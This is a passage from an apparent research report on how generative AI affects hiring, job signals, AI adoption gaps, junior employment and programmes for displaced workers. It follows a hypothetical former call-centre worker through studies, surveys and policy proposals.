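The 14% gain goes to people with low ability in the model, who are not necessarily those without credentials. Galdin and Silbert infer this hidden ability from bids and effort, and visible characteristics such as a freelancer's reputation explain only about 3% of it. A capable person with few credentials relies more than anyone on the cover letter to show what she can do, so she is one of the people who lose if letters no longer show ability.

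Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of a button on the same site that wrote proposals for paying members. Using data on more than 5 million applications, they found that access to the button made proposals more tailored, especially for people whose earlier ones had been generic. It may also have raised the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile. Across the whole market, the link between a tailored proposal and a reply weakened by 52%. It also weakened for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't distinguish them from those written with it.

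Employers relied more on freelancers' reputation scores, which reflect past work on the site and are harder to fake. The link between these scores and replies strengthened by 22%. Chen and Meng had predicted that AI would push employers back towards credentials, and this is a related shift, though towards work history rather than degrees. It could hurt displaced workers, because someone entering a new occupation has no record in it. Denise's eleven years would help her at a call centre, but perhaps very little at a bookkeeping firm.

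However, Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the number of people hired, contrary to Galdin and Silbert's simulation. Cui and colleagues call their finding preliminary, and their data cover only the first five months after the tool appeared. The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas in reality the signal lost about half its value, so the simulation is best read as an estimate of how much the market could lose.

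Ordinary job applications show a similar pattern. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less. IO+'s news summary, *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026), adds that the part about motivation, often the most important to recruiters, hardly changed. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

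Job seekers can probably still gain by editing an AI-drafted cover letter themselves. On Freelancer.com, most people submitted the AI's draft with little or no editing. The same freelancer was more likely to get an offer when she spent longer editing. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher offer rate, compared with an average rate of around 0.44%. Freelancers may have edited more carefully when a job suited them, so editing may explain only part of the difference.

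### Interviews by AI

If letters reveal less, employers can try to learn more by talking to applicants, and AI makes that cheaper. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or a voice AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, or about 112 offers for every 100 made to the same number of applicants interviewed by humans. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive.

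Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to consistency. Recruiters vary in what they ask, and an applicant can lose out because her recruiter forgot to ask the question she would have answered best. The AI covered the topics more evenly while still responding to what each person said, and its interviews contained more of the information recruiters use. That could help someone like Denise, whose strengths don't appear in her list of qualifications.

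The result applies more narrowly than the number of applicants suggests. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, all the applications went to a single firm. The firm randomly gave some applicants a choice of interviewer, so not all of them belong in the comparison between human and AI interviews. It must also have had room to make extra offers. With a fixed number of posts, applicants who interviewed well with the AI would have taken offers from the others, as in the Danish trial. And since people made the final decisions, the experiment can't show how applicants would fare if the AI made those too.

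Because AI interviews are cheap, employers may add them as an extra stage, which shifts work onto applicants. In *Better Together* (2025), an employer asked applicants to do an AI interview before a recruiter considered them. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of those invited completed it. The researchers note that finishing it may reveal a stronger interest in the job, which would make the interview a signal in Spence's sense. But some people can spare the time more easily than others. If every employer required such an interview, a person applying for 20 jobs a week would spend more than ten hours on them, and someone caring for a child might complete few, even if she would be good at the work.

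### Degrees, AI skills and licences

Several large employers, including Google, IBM and Delta, and some US states have dropped degree requirements for some jobs. That should help people like Denise, but hiring hardly changed after such announcements, according to 2024 research by Fuller, Langer and Nager that Baier and Meyer cite. Employers still treat a degree as evidence of qualities they can't observe. Dropping the requirement gives recruiters no new way to judge applicants, and less informative letters make the problem worse. Employers may have changed since 2024, but this research suggests that the announcements alone are a poor guide to hiring.

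AI skills might help displaced workers get interviews. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, compared pairs of invented CVs and chose whom to interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an invitation by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the job. It partly or fully made up for having less education or being about 60 instead of 32, especially for office assistant jobs. An AI certificate usually helped little more than claiming the skill, but office assistant candidates without a degree gained up to 25 points if they had a short online certificate from a university.

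A certificate like that takes far less time than a degree, so this is among the more hopeful results for displaced clerical workers. But the recruiters were choosing between two invented CVs, which is much easier than sorting a pile of real ones, and they didn't have to hire anyone. The candidates without degrees also had a vocational certificate in office administration and several years' experience of similar work, so they were better prepared for the job than Denise would be. Recruiters who seldom used AI themselves were less impressed by AI skills.

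The advantage may not last either. Anyone can write "prompt engineering" on a CV, and if most applicants do, recruiters will learn as little from it as Freelancer.com's clients now learn from a tailored proposal. Certificates should hold their value longer if the course is hard enough that some people fail. An employer could also set a short supervised task, which would let Denise demonstrate a skill she taught herself.

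A recruiter can overlook a missing degree but not a missing licence. Denise would not need a licence to work as a bookkeeper or on a hospital's patient-services desk. She would need one to work as a practical nurse, and she might need one to work as a claims adjuster, since some US states license adjusters, usually after a course or an exam.

Licensing rules are a practical problem for tools that match people to jobs by skills. Compass might find that a woman who has spent years looking after a sick parent has many of the same skills as a nurse. Because it also adjusts its recommendations for the number of openings nearby, a shortage of nurses would push the job up her list, even though no hospital could legally hire her for it. In Bied and colleagues' terms, her chance of being hired is zero until she has the licence. A matching tool for US job seekers would therefore need a record of each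 state's licensing rules.

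## Usage, survey and payroll data: who gains so far

In most trials so far, researchers decided who got an AI tool and often showed people how to use it. Outside trials, people and their employers decide whether to use one, and employers also decide whom to hire. Surveys show who uses AI, while payroll records and online résumés show which workers are doing worse. Because these sources lack random assignment, they are better at describing what has happened than at explaining why.

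### The adoption gap

The adoption gap is the difference between groups in how many people use AI and how much they use it. In the United States, it closely follows income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives Census Bureau figures, collected in June 2025 and released in April 2026, on whether anyone in a household had used AI in the previous two months.

| Group | Share reporting household AI use |
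|---|---|
| Income under $25,000 | 40.2% |
| Income of $150,000 or more | 76.7% |
| Did not finish high school | 29.6% |
| High-school diploma or GED | 46.1% |
| Some college or an associate's degree | 55.8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 74.9% |

A household counts as a user even if only one member asked a chatbot a single question, so these figures don't show whether AI helps. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites a later question in the same survey. Among people who had used AI, 53% of those earning more than $150,000 felt it made them more productive, compared with 30% of those earning under $25,000.

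The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that by March 2026 about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. Some 46% of workers with a bachelor's degree had used it to interpret, translate or summarise information, compared with 16% of those with a high-school diploma or less. The gap is smaller among people who already use AI at work, where 75% of those with a degree and 59% of the least educated had used it in the previous week. Education therefore seems to matter more for whether people start using AI at work than for whether they keep using it.

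Surveys disagree about how common AI is at work. In the Federal Reserve's household survey of October 2025, only one worker in four had used generative AI on the job, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Census figure is probably higher because its definition of AI includes tools such as voice recognition, and because the Census survey took place five months later. But the Federal Reserve found an even wider gap by education. People with graduate degrees were more than four times as likely to use AI at work as people with a high-school diploma.

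The polling firm Focaldata surveyed about 4,000 workers in the United States and Britain for the *Financial Times* in February and March 2026. The newspaper's *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens* reports that more than 60% of the highest earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Focaldata (2026) puts daily use among all workers at under one in five, so the highest-earning group is probably no more than about a tenth of the workforce.

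The poll found that the gap in AI use is mainly between occupations. Junior lawyers and accountants use AI about as much as senior ones, and both use it far more than lower-paid people in the same industries. If so, for Denise, the former insurance call handler, regular AI use would more likely follow from getting a certain kind of job than lead to one.

Employer training was the strongest driver of AI use in the poll. Some of that link may run the other way, because firms tend to train people whose work already calls for AI. But Google's chief economist told the newspaper that a training session for British workers tripled daily use among women over 55, so training probably has an effect. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that people whose employer pays for an AI subscription are far more likely to use AI for work than people on free versions. Workers who are laid off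 lose access to both the training and the subscription.

A person's occupation is an imperfect guide to whether they use AI. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a St. Louis Fed working paper, based on a survey of nearly 14,000 workers, in which measures of AI exposure explained only about half of the differences in use between occupations. The measures predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 16.8% did, because privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes make them cautious. Workers' use of AI depended less on their age, education or occupation than on whether they had already spent time experimenting with it. This is compatible with the Census figures if graduates are more likely to have experimented.

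The gap may close by itself. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the *Financial Times* that a similar gap in the use of personal computers disappeared as they spread, though he would worry if this one took a decade or two to close. The survey organisation NORC found that AI use was growing fastest among lower-income Americans. But fast growth from a low base can still leave people further behind. If one group goes from 10% to 20% while another goes from 50% to 65%, the first group's use has doubled, but the gap has grown from 40 points to 45.

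### AI use among people without work

In the June 2025 Census figures, 44.1% of unemployed respondents reported household AI use, compared with 66.7% of employed ones. The unemployed group may include retirees and others who aren't looking for work, so the rate among jobseekers could be higher.

In Gallup's early 2026 survey, 62% of laid-off workers used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed workers, James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. The difference remained after Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. It was largest in the technology industry, where Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026) gives a predicted layoff risk of 18% for people who used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who used it at least monthly. The survey covered more than 23,000 workers, but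 only 660 had been laid off.

James and Pendell think regular users may be better protected from layoffs. But companies may have given AI tools to the teams they planned to keep, or early users may already have been the stronger performers. In either case, learning to use a chatbot would not have saved the other workers' jobs.

Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main cause, far below the share of job cuts that employers attribute to AI in their announcements. James and Pendell acknowledge that workers may not know what lay behind a "restructuring", and employers may prefer to blame technology rather than weak sales.

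None of these surveys shows what unemployed people use AI for. Among all adults, the most common use was finding information (35.1%), but only 13.8% of those who had used AI trusted the information they got. The job-search trials are still better evidence on people out of work.

### Who succeeds with a coding agent

People can use AI without getting anything useful from it. The largest study of the gap between use and benefit is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code writes and runs code on a user's instructions. Anthropic makes it, so the company has a commercial interest in the results.

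A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who corrected whom, not on whether they could program. An accountant who had never written code would count as an expert if they could state exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must follow.

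The model also rated whether each session succeeded. The strictest measure, verified success, required firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up with no code written, when a session ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% for everyone above novice |

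Most of the gain comes from reaching the middle of the scale. Claude also takes more actions per instruction for experts, about 12 compared with five for novices.

A background in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers did slightly better.

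Both sides of the dispute over credentials can use these results. Optimists can point out that people without programming training now produce working programs almost as often as professionals, so AI has partly replaced an expensive skill. Sceptics can reply that novices do half as well with the same tool, so AI still rewards what people already know. The two claims are compatible because the AI supplies the coding knowledge, while the person still has to know what the program should do. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

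Denise knows how insurance complaints work, so she might get a coding agent to build a program that sorts them by type and urgency. If she asked for bookkeeping software, she might not notice that it handled sales tax wrongly. A working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit, which is encouraging because a short course might provide it. This also supports teaching displaced workers the basics of a field before teaching them to use AI, as two of the researchers behind the experiment at IG recommended.

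The link between expertise and success may be partly an artefact, since the same kind of model judged both from the same transcript. Someone who gives precise instructions and says "yes, that works" will look more expert and leave clearer evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, which accounts for some differences between users but not for how clearly they express themselves. It also could not tell whether anyone used the programs afterwards.

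The users are also not typical of their occupations. beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income* quotes a survey in which 80% of weekly Claude users lived in households earning at least $100,000, compared with about half of US adults. The lawyers and managers who do nearly as well as engineers with a coding tool are those who chose to try one.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

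The most closely watched employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the American customer-service study, in which AI helped novices most.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, compared with 6% overall. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, a gap of 19%. A year earlier the gap was 15%. The 13% that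 many accounts still quote comes from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from young workers leaving or losing those jobs more often than others. Researchers in Sweden found much the same, according to ProMarket, although Swedish rules make it hard to dismiss anyone except the most recent hires, so firms there would probably have cut back by hiring less anyway.

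Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rose, especially among experienced workers, where people mostly use AI to assist them. The three economists suspect that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained through practice. Employers have changed headcount more than base salaries.

Dropping technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the pattern, and neither does adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. Remote work is a more disputed explanation. Other economists, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explains much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but the gap in the payroll data remains after adjusting for remote work.

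Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 to 9 percentage points. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI hurts them because it replaces what degrees teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

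Timing is also a problem because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since its 2020 peak, and about 13 of those points only undo the boom. The other 17 put young workers in exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal would not explain.

The ADP firms are larger than average, so they may also be unrepresentative. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services but different results for education, health and public administration. For these reasons Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Stanford Digital Economy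 Lab (2026) also cites a study in which employment rose in more exposed sectors up to 2024.

The payroll study uses ages 22 to 25 as a stand-in for inexperience, but a 45-year-old who changes occupation is inexperienced too. The study would count Denise among older workers, who show no gap, even if she applied for the same entry-level post as a 23-year-old. Its results for occupations with few graduates are more relevant to her. In those occupations, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 30, not just 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that experience may protect people in such occupations less.

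### Junior staff at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, define juniors by position, so a newcomer of any age can count. They use online résumés and job advertisements for more than 280,000 US firms to compare those that adopted generative AI with those that did not. A firm counts as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These were under 4% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

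Junior employment followed the same path at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower than at the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. Adopters hired fewer juniors, though they also lost fewer and promoted slightly more.

The shared trend over the previous eight years makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between occupations. But the decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline may be temporary. Their measure also misses firms whose staff use AI without any special recruitment, so the estimate is probably too small.

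The two economists also compared the tasks listed in job advertisements over time. In adopters' advertisements for junior posts, tasks that AI can do became less common, but tasks typical of senior staff did not start to appear. If AI were levelling expertise at these firms, some senior tasks should have moved into junior posts.

### Missing white-collar jobs

A third kind of evidence compares employment with its earlier trend. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

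An estimate like this depends heavily on the choice of trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, had earlier reached twice the figure for finance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). If the trend had slowed to 400,000 a year for other reasons, there would be about half a million fewer "missing" jobs over three years, with no change in actual employment.

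Employment in these sectors fell by 1.9% between its peak in November 2022 and early 2026, while private employment elsewhere rose by 4.1%. Their output kept growing, so each worker produced more. AI could explain this, but Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists other possible causes, including firms correcting their excessive hiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations.

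Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as difficult as in a major recession. Meanwhile, headlines from September 2026 on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page describe one of the best job markets in years for Americans without degrees. That is good news for Denise if she wants to leave office work, but it doesn't mean that AI tools are helping people without degrees. They may be doing more of the work that AI can't do.

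Evidence on pay is mixed. In an analysis by the investment firm Apollo, described by Lichtenberg, real wages after 2023 grew 6.7 percentage points less in the occupations that use AI most than in those that use it least. Among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, the gap was 10.7 points. Employment did not change significantly. In the payroll study, by contrast, employment adjusted but base pay hardly did. Apollo's high-use group contains only 11 of 321 occupations, so a few unusual ones could account for the result.

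### Why the experiments look more hopeful

Experiments mostly find that AI helps less skilled workers catch up, but usage, survey and payroll data show that workers who are already ahead use AI more and that junior staff are losing ground. Both can be true of the same workplace. Suppose that, given identical claims, a junior claims handler at an insurer settles 10 a day and a senior settles 20. If an experiment finds that an AI assistant adds 5 claims a day for juniors and 2 for seniors, the seniors go from twice as productive as the juniors to about one and a half times as productive.

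**Who chooses to use AI.** Suppose the insurer now makes the assistant optional, and 60% of seniors and 16% of juniors use it, the same shares as the top and lower earners in the *Financial Times* poll. The average junior now settles 10.8 claims and the average senior 21.2, so the seniors are still almost twice as productive. The tool has the same effect on each user as in the experiment, but too few juniors use it for the gap to close. Imas gives this explanation in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*. Experiments provide training, a clear task and time to try the tool, and most workplaces don't. Imas cites a study of 500 firms that bought AI coding tools. Eighteen months later, only about half of the engineers had started using them. In Denmark, the workers who took up ChatGPT were earning more before it existed.

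Differences in workers' use of AI explain differences in their productivity, but they can't explain why employers hire fewer juniors, because an applicant's use of AI doesn't affect whether a firm advertises the job.

**Tasks and jobs.** In practice, juniors and seniors at the insurer do not handle identical claims. Suppose juniors spend 30 of their 40 hours a week summarising medical reports, and seniors spend 8 because they mostly deal with disputes. If AI halves the time a summary takes, the insurer needs 15 fewer hours from each junior and 4 fewer from each senior, so six or seven juniors could do the work of ten. The tool still helps a junior more than a senior with any given report, as the experiment found, but juniors also spend more of their time on the work it shortens.

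The insurer could use the spare hours to teach juniors to handle disputes. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, such training is the only force that offsets the fall in demand for juniors. Their evidence that it is not happening much comes from job advertisements.

Like the contact centres, the insurer can shrink by not replacing juniors who leave. An economist who then studies the remaining juniors finds that the tool helps them, but the sample leaves out the people who would have been hired to replace those who left.

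Payroll records show the missing jobs but not what happened to the people. Many young Americans seem to have found other work, since growth in occupations less exposed to AI made up for most of the decline in exposed ones. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only 1.9%. Displaced workers can also move to less exposed work, but Denise is more likely than a 23-year-old to take a pay cut to do so.

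**One worker's gain and the whole market.** An experiment compares people who have a tool with people who don't, while prices, wages and the number of customers stay the same. Once every insurer has the tool, all three can change, which is why claims handlers could either gain or lose in the worked example on pay. Lichtinger describes a model, built with Hosseini, in which the predicted productivity gains widen pay differences while lower barriers to entry narrow them. The result for workers as a whole depends on which force is stronger, and an experiment in one firm can't measure either force.

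The employment studies also compare groups, which creates a related weakness. If five of 100 young people in exposed jobs move to a group of 100 in other jobs, the groups become 95 and 105, a gap of about 10%, although nobody is out of work. For the same reason, Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that a 9% fall in junior employment at adopting firms, relative to other firms, does not mean a 9% fall across the economy. Some of the juniors those firms didn't hire may now work for their competitors.

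## Programmes and policies that decide whom the tools serve

People who use AI heavily at work mostly got it through an employer, so somebody else has to supply it to people who have lost their jobs. In 2026, companies, charities and state governments began several programmes that offer these people AI tools, training or cash. None appears to have published results on employment or pay yet, so the best way to judge them is by who pays, who controls the tools, who can take part and what the organisers will measure.

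### RAISE US

Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched the non-profit RAISE US in June 2026 with more than $500 million in commitments. The launch announcement, Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), names Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as anchor partners. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reports that the total had passed $735 million by late October, after Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family joined. The group does not disclose how much each donor gave.

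RAISE US works through state governments, employers and training providers, which run the programmes, so displaced workers can't sign up with it directly. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas it supports an AI platform that guides students and jobseekers towards courses and employers. In Maryland it will help set up an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start businesses and, according to the Maryland Governor's Office, test incentives for companies to retrain staff. It also plans to pilot wage insurance and short-time compensation, in which a firm cuts everyone's hours instead of dismissing some people and the state replaces part of the lost pay.

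In an earlier trial, the French job-search site Bob Emploi gave personal advice to thousands of people without getting more of them into work, so the Arkansas platform's links to employers may matter more than its advice. The Maryland accelerator would put people like Denise, the former insurance call handler, in roughly the position of the Kenyan business owners, some of whom did worse with an AI adviser in another trial.

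RAISE US plans to judge itself by whether workers "land and keep good jobs". The announcement promises research with academics but doesn't commit the group to random assignment, so a high placement rate might not show that the programmes worked. The National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership* schedules the first shared findings for February 2027, eight months after the launch, which is too early to show whether workers kept their jobs.

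If the group spent its $735 million on training at $13,000 a place, it would buy about 56,500 places. At the average effects in the retraining trials, that would put only 1,100 to 1,700 more people in work. The money's value therefore depends on finding something that governments can copy. That is also Raimondo's plan, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) quotes Raimondo as hoping that Congress will later adopt what the states have tested.

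The funders have a stake in what the group finds, because some sell AI and others are large employers that could use it to cut staff. If training works, the case for taxing these companies or slowing them down weakens. One useful safeguard is that the group's Policy Lab, which will test policies and make recommendations, takes no corporate money.

Workers' organisations have less formal power in the group. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, sits on its advisory board but not its board of directors. The advisers also include David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, who have written some of the main research on AI and jobs, so a fully independent evaluation would probably need other economists. Raimondo also co-chairs the Urban Institute's bipartisan *Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce*, which will write policy playbooks over the next year, so she will have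 a large influence on both the pilots and the recommendations.

### Skill records, certificates and job platforms

Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million over four years in grants, technical support and credits for using Claude. Health programmes in poorer countries will get the largest share. In the United States, the partners plan to develop portable records of people's skills and certificates, career guidance for new and retraining workers, and tools that link data on training courses to later jobs and pay. (Anthropic's other $200 million pledge, which WGAU's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026) describes, is for research.)

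A portable record addresses lack of proof, one of the barriers facing people without credentials. If Denise passed a supervised bookkeeping test, she could show any employer the result. But the record's value depends on who vouches for its entries, and a skill she entered herself would persuade a recruiter no more than a line on her CV. Work Shift also reports that many experts privately doubt that such tools will reach enough people or be useful to enough employers. Employers have little reason to check records that few applicants have, which in turn gives applicants little reason to keep them.

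The link between courses and jobs could be more valuable, because people with federal training vouchers still can't compare courses by their results when choosing one. But the partners would need states to share their wage records, and the obstacles to that are more political than technical.

The collaboration began when the Gates Foundation tested Claude and other leading models on questions about education and job search. The results were mixed, with room for improvement in accuracy, tone and bias. The foundation and Anthropic then worked on free resources for getting better answers, which could be as simple as a sheet of suggested prompts. Anthropic also benefits, because what it learns from these projects improves its product.

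Google has also announced research on AI's economic effects and training for workers. OpenAI says that part of the $1 billion its foundation plans to spend in 2026 will go towards practical responses to AI's effects on jobs. In September 2025 it also announced a jobs platform and a plan to certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030. If it does both, OpenAI would sell the tool, certify people's skill in using it and run the marketplace where employers look for them, so recruiters would have good reason to ask how many people fail the certification test.

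Publicly funded programmes have different requirements. Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative* describes a federal plan to spend up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs for AI education and training, or $4 million each. Workforce Pell, which has let low-income students use federal grants for short courses since July 2026, is stricter. Its courses must place 70% of their students in jobs and pass a check on what those students later earn. None of the company programmes has published a target as firm. However, a college can reach 70% by turning away people who are hard to place instead of teaching better.

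### Anthropic's policy framework

Anthropic (2026) also published proposals for US government policy in June. They fall into three tiers, triggered mainly by the unemployment rate.

| Tier | Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed jobs, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, grants for sector programmes, AI job matching |
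| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules that slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, with new taxes and universal basic income as options to study |

Denise would be in the first tier, where wage insurance is the measure that would help her soonest. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also acknowledges that the investment accounts would do nothing about displacement in the near term, because they need years to grow.

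The trigger would be slow to respond to the kind of harm recorded so far. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would mean about 8.5 million more people out of work at the same time. That is more than the 7.4 million whom employers displaced over the whole of 2023 to 2025, most of whom weren't unemployed at once. A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave would barely affect the rate. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, underemployment and labour's share of income, but it doesn't say what levels should prompt a response.

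The company's interests are easiest to see in the timing. The federal government would pay for most of the first tier, and Anthropic supports rules on the pace of displacement only in the second tier, and only if they bind every firm. That condition is reasonable, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Taxes on AI use are only a candidate for the third tier. However, the framework suggests funding the accounts partly with shares in AI companies and says these companies should pay their fair share, and Work Shift reports that Anthropic's founders have called for a tax on AI labs to help pay for job training.

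### Cash for people who lost work to AI

The AI Dividend is a much smaller programme that gives money directly to the people affected. In March 2026, two non-profits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, began paying $1,000 a month to a first group of 25 to 50 people, according to Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month*. Participants also get mentoring and work on projects they can show to employers. One participant, a former trucker who went through several coding bootcamps, is building a chatbot to help newly unemployed people with benefits and healthcare.

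Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026) describes participants as laid-off tech workers and people struggling to get a first job in tech. *Laid Off by AI?* (de Boer) gives a wider list that includes call-centre staff, copywriters and journalists, so Denise could probably apply. The payment is worth about $230 a week. If her state also let her keep her unemployment benefits, she would have around $600 of her former $800 a week.

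The organisers started with $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year. They hoped to distribute $3 million. BIEN (2026), a network that promotes basic income, quotes a report that they planned to press the big AI companies for the rest. BIEN objects to calling the programme a "basic income", a term it reserves for payments that everyone gets without conditions. One of the organisers agrees that the programme is targeted and lasts only six to twelve months.

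The organisers are collecting data on how the money helps participants, but the pilot has too few people to show much about employment. Even with 50 people in the programme and 50 similar people outside it, a difference in employment rates of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The pilot can show how people use the money and whether they finish the training, and it might help the organisers design a proper trial.

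In a larger study of cash alone, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $14 million of his own money into the research. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group and did not clearly move into better jobs. Most had not recently lost a career, so cash might do more for someone who needs a few months to retrain. Google has helped fund pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid roughly $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a reporter who followed recipients describes a woman who supported her toddler, mother and sister while attending community college. The reporter thinks the money's main benefits would never appear in economic data.

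### Can AI help steer its own deployment?

AI companies can see how people use their products long before official statistics show any effect on jobs. Anthropic sorts Claude conversations by occupation and publishes the results, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such data in their payroll study to separate occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those where it mostly assists them. A government office could watch for occupations shifting from assistance to automation, then check whether employers there were advertising fewer jobs.

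Nobody appears to have tested whether usage data would have predicted job losses. Anthropic concedes that one company's data is incomplete. If Denise's employer bought its system from a different supplier, Claude's figures would have shown little activity in her occupation before the layoffs. Anthropic also proposes that the law should require AI labs, including itself, to report on how customers use their models and what happens to the workforce. That would be better than voluntary publication, which a company can stop when the figures become embarrassing.

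Written notice of a layoff did not detectably help displaced workers find new jobs. A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and an early one might be more useful to a training provider, which could open a course six months before the local call centre closed.

AI can also speed up the research that policymakers rely on. Claude extracted the trial results for Roodman and Massenkoff's review of retraining, which would otherwise have taken researchers weeks. One of the reviewers works for the company that makes Claude, which is a reason for someone else to re-read a random sample of the trials by hand. The review's conclusion that existing programmes could not cope with mass unemployment was at least uncomfortable for the AI industry.

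Tools for workers themselves are rarer. In 2020, shoppers for the US delivery company Shipt suspected that a new pay formula had cut their earnings. They texted screenshots of their pay receipts to a simple program that an MIT researcher had built with a workers' group, and the pooled figures showed that many of them were right. A union could now use a language model to compare the automation clauses in hundreds of contracts or to estimate how many hours a new system saves. AI might also help workers agree on what they want. In a 2024 Google DeepMind experiment, members of the British public preferred an AI's draft of their group's common position to a human mediator's 56% of the time. That experiment covered political questions, and no trial seems to have tested whether any such tool raises workers' pay or changes an employer's plans.

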